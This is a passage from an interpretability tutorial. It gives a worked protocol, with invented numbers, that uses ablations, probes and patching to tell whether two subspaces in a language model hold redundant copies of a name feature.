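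The importance scores also don't reveal redundancy. If two pieces are perfect copies and one is marked as important, the other can be masked in any way without harm. The method penalises unnecessary importance, which favours marking only one, so the pair looks like a single location. In an additive or conjunctive code, both parts would have to be marked.

With only two subspaces, a researcher can use a grid of partial ablations instead of an adversary. The four arms are the corners of a square whose axes are the fractions of A and B that remain. Running the model with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of each takes 25 runs and covers the square reasonably well.

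### A protocol for one behaviour and two subspaces

Suppose a researcher has two candidate subspaces for the payer's name, with A in an earlier layer than B. The numbers are invented.

1. **Set the baseline.** Measure the margin between the two names on 400 prompts with balanced answers, and use mean ablation throughout. The intact margin is 4.0 logits. Removing matched random subspaces, singly or together, lowers it by at most 0.1.

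2. **Remove A and B together.** The drop is 3.6. A drop near 0.1 would rule out all six rows for this pair, perhaps because another copy exists elsewhere. The remaining 0.4 of the margin comes from outside the pair.

3. **Remove each one alone.** The drops are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which rules out every row except active copies and a dormant backup. Drops of about 3.6 and 0 would have left a single location or an unused copy, and 3.6 for each would have left a conjunctive code. Two substantial drops adding up to 3.6 would have left an additive code. A clearly negative drop would suggest that one subspace opposes the behaviour, which isn't in the table.

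4. **Train a probe for the name on B in the intact model.** It is right on 94 per cent of new prompts, which rules out a fully dormant backup. Chance accuracy would have ruled out active copies. If step 3 had left a single location and an unused copy, this probe would have separated them. If step 3 had left a conjunctive code, a successful probe would have ruled it out and suggested that A passes the name on to B.

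5. **Remove A while holding B at its intact values.** The drop is 0.6, compared with 0.4 when B could respond. B's response therefore repairs only 0.2 logits. A fully dormant backup would have given a drop of about 3.6.

6. **Scale A and B down together.** This checks the additive code again without removing either subspace alone.

| Share of A and B kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
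| Additive prediction | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Prediction for two full copies | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Measured margin | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The measured margins rule out a plain additive code. They fit two parts that each supply about nine-tenths of what later layers use, which agrees with the small drops from single ablations in step 3. If the margins had formed a straight line, an additive code would have been possible again, and repair elsewhere might have explained those small drops.

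7. **Swap in A's component from other prompts.** Values from prompts that leave the payer undecided lower the margin by 0.4, the same as ablation, so the small drop in step 3 doesn't depend on using the mean. Values from "Ben" prompts lower it by about 3.7 on every pair, as active copies predict. A fall of about 7.2 on every pair would have pointed back to a dormant backup or a single location. Falls of 7.2 on some pairs and 0 on others would have pointed to a conjunctive code.
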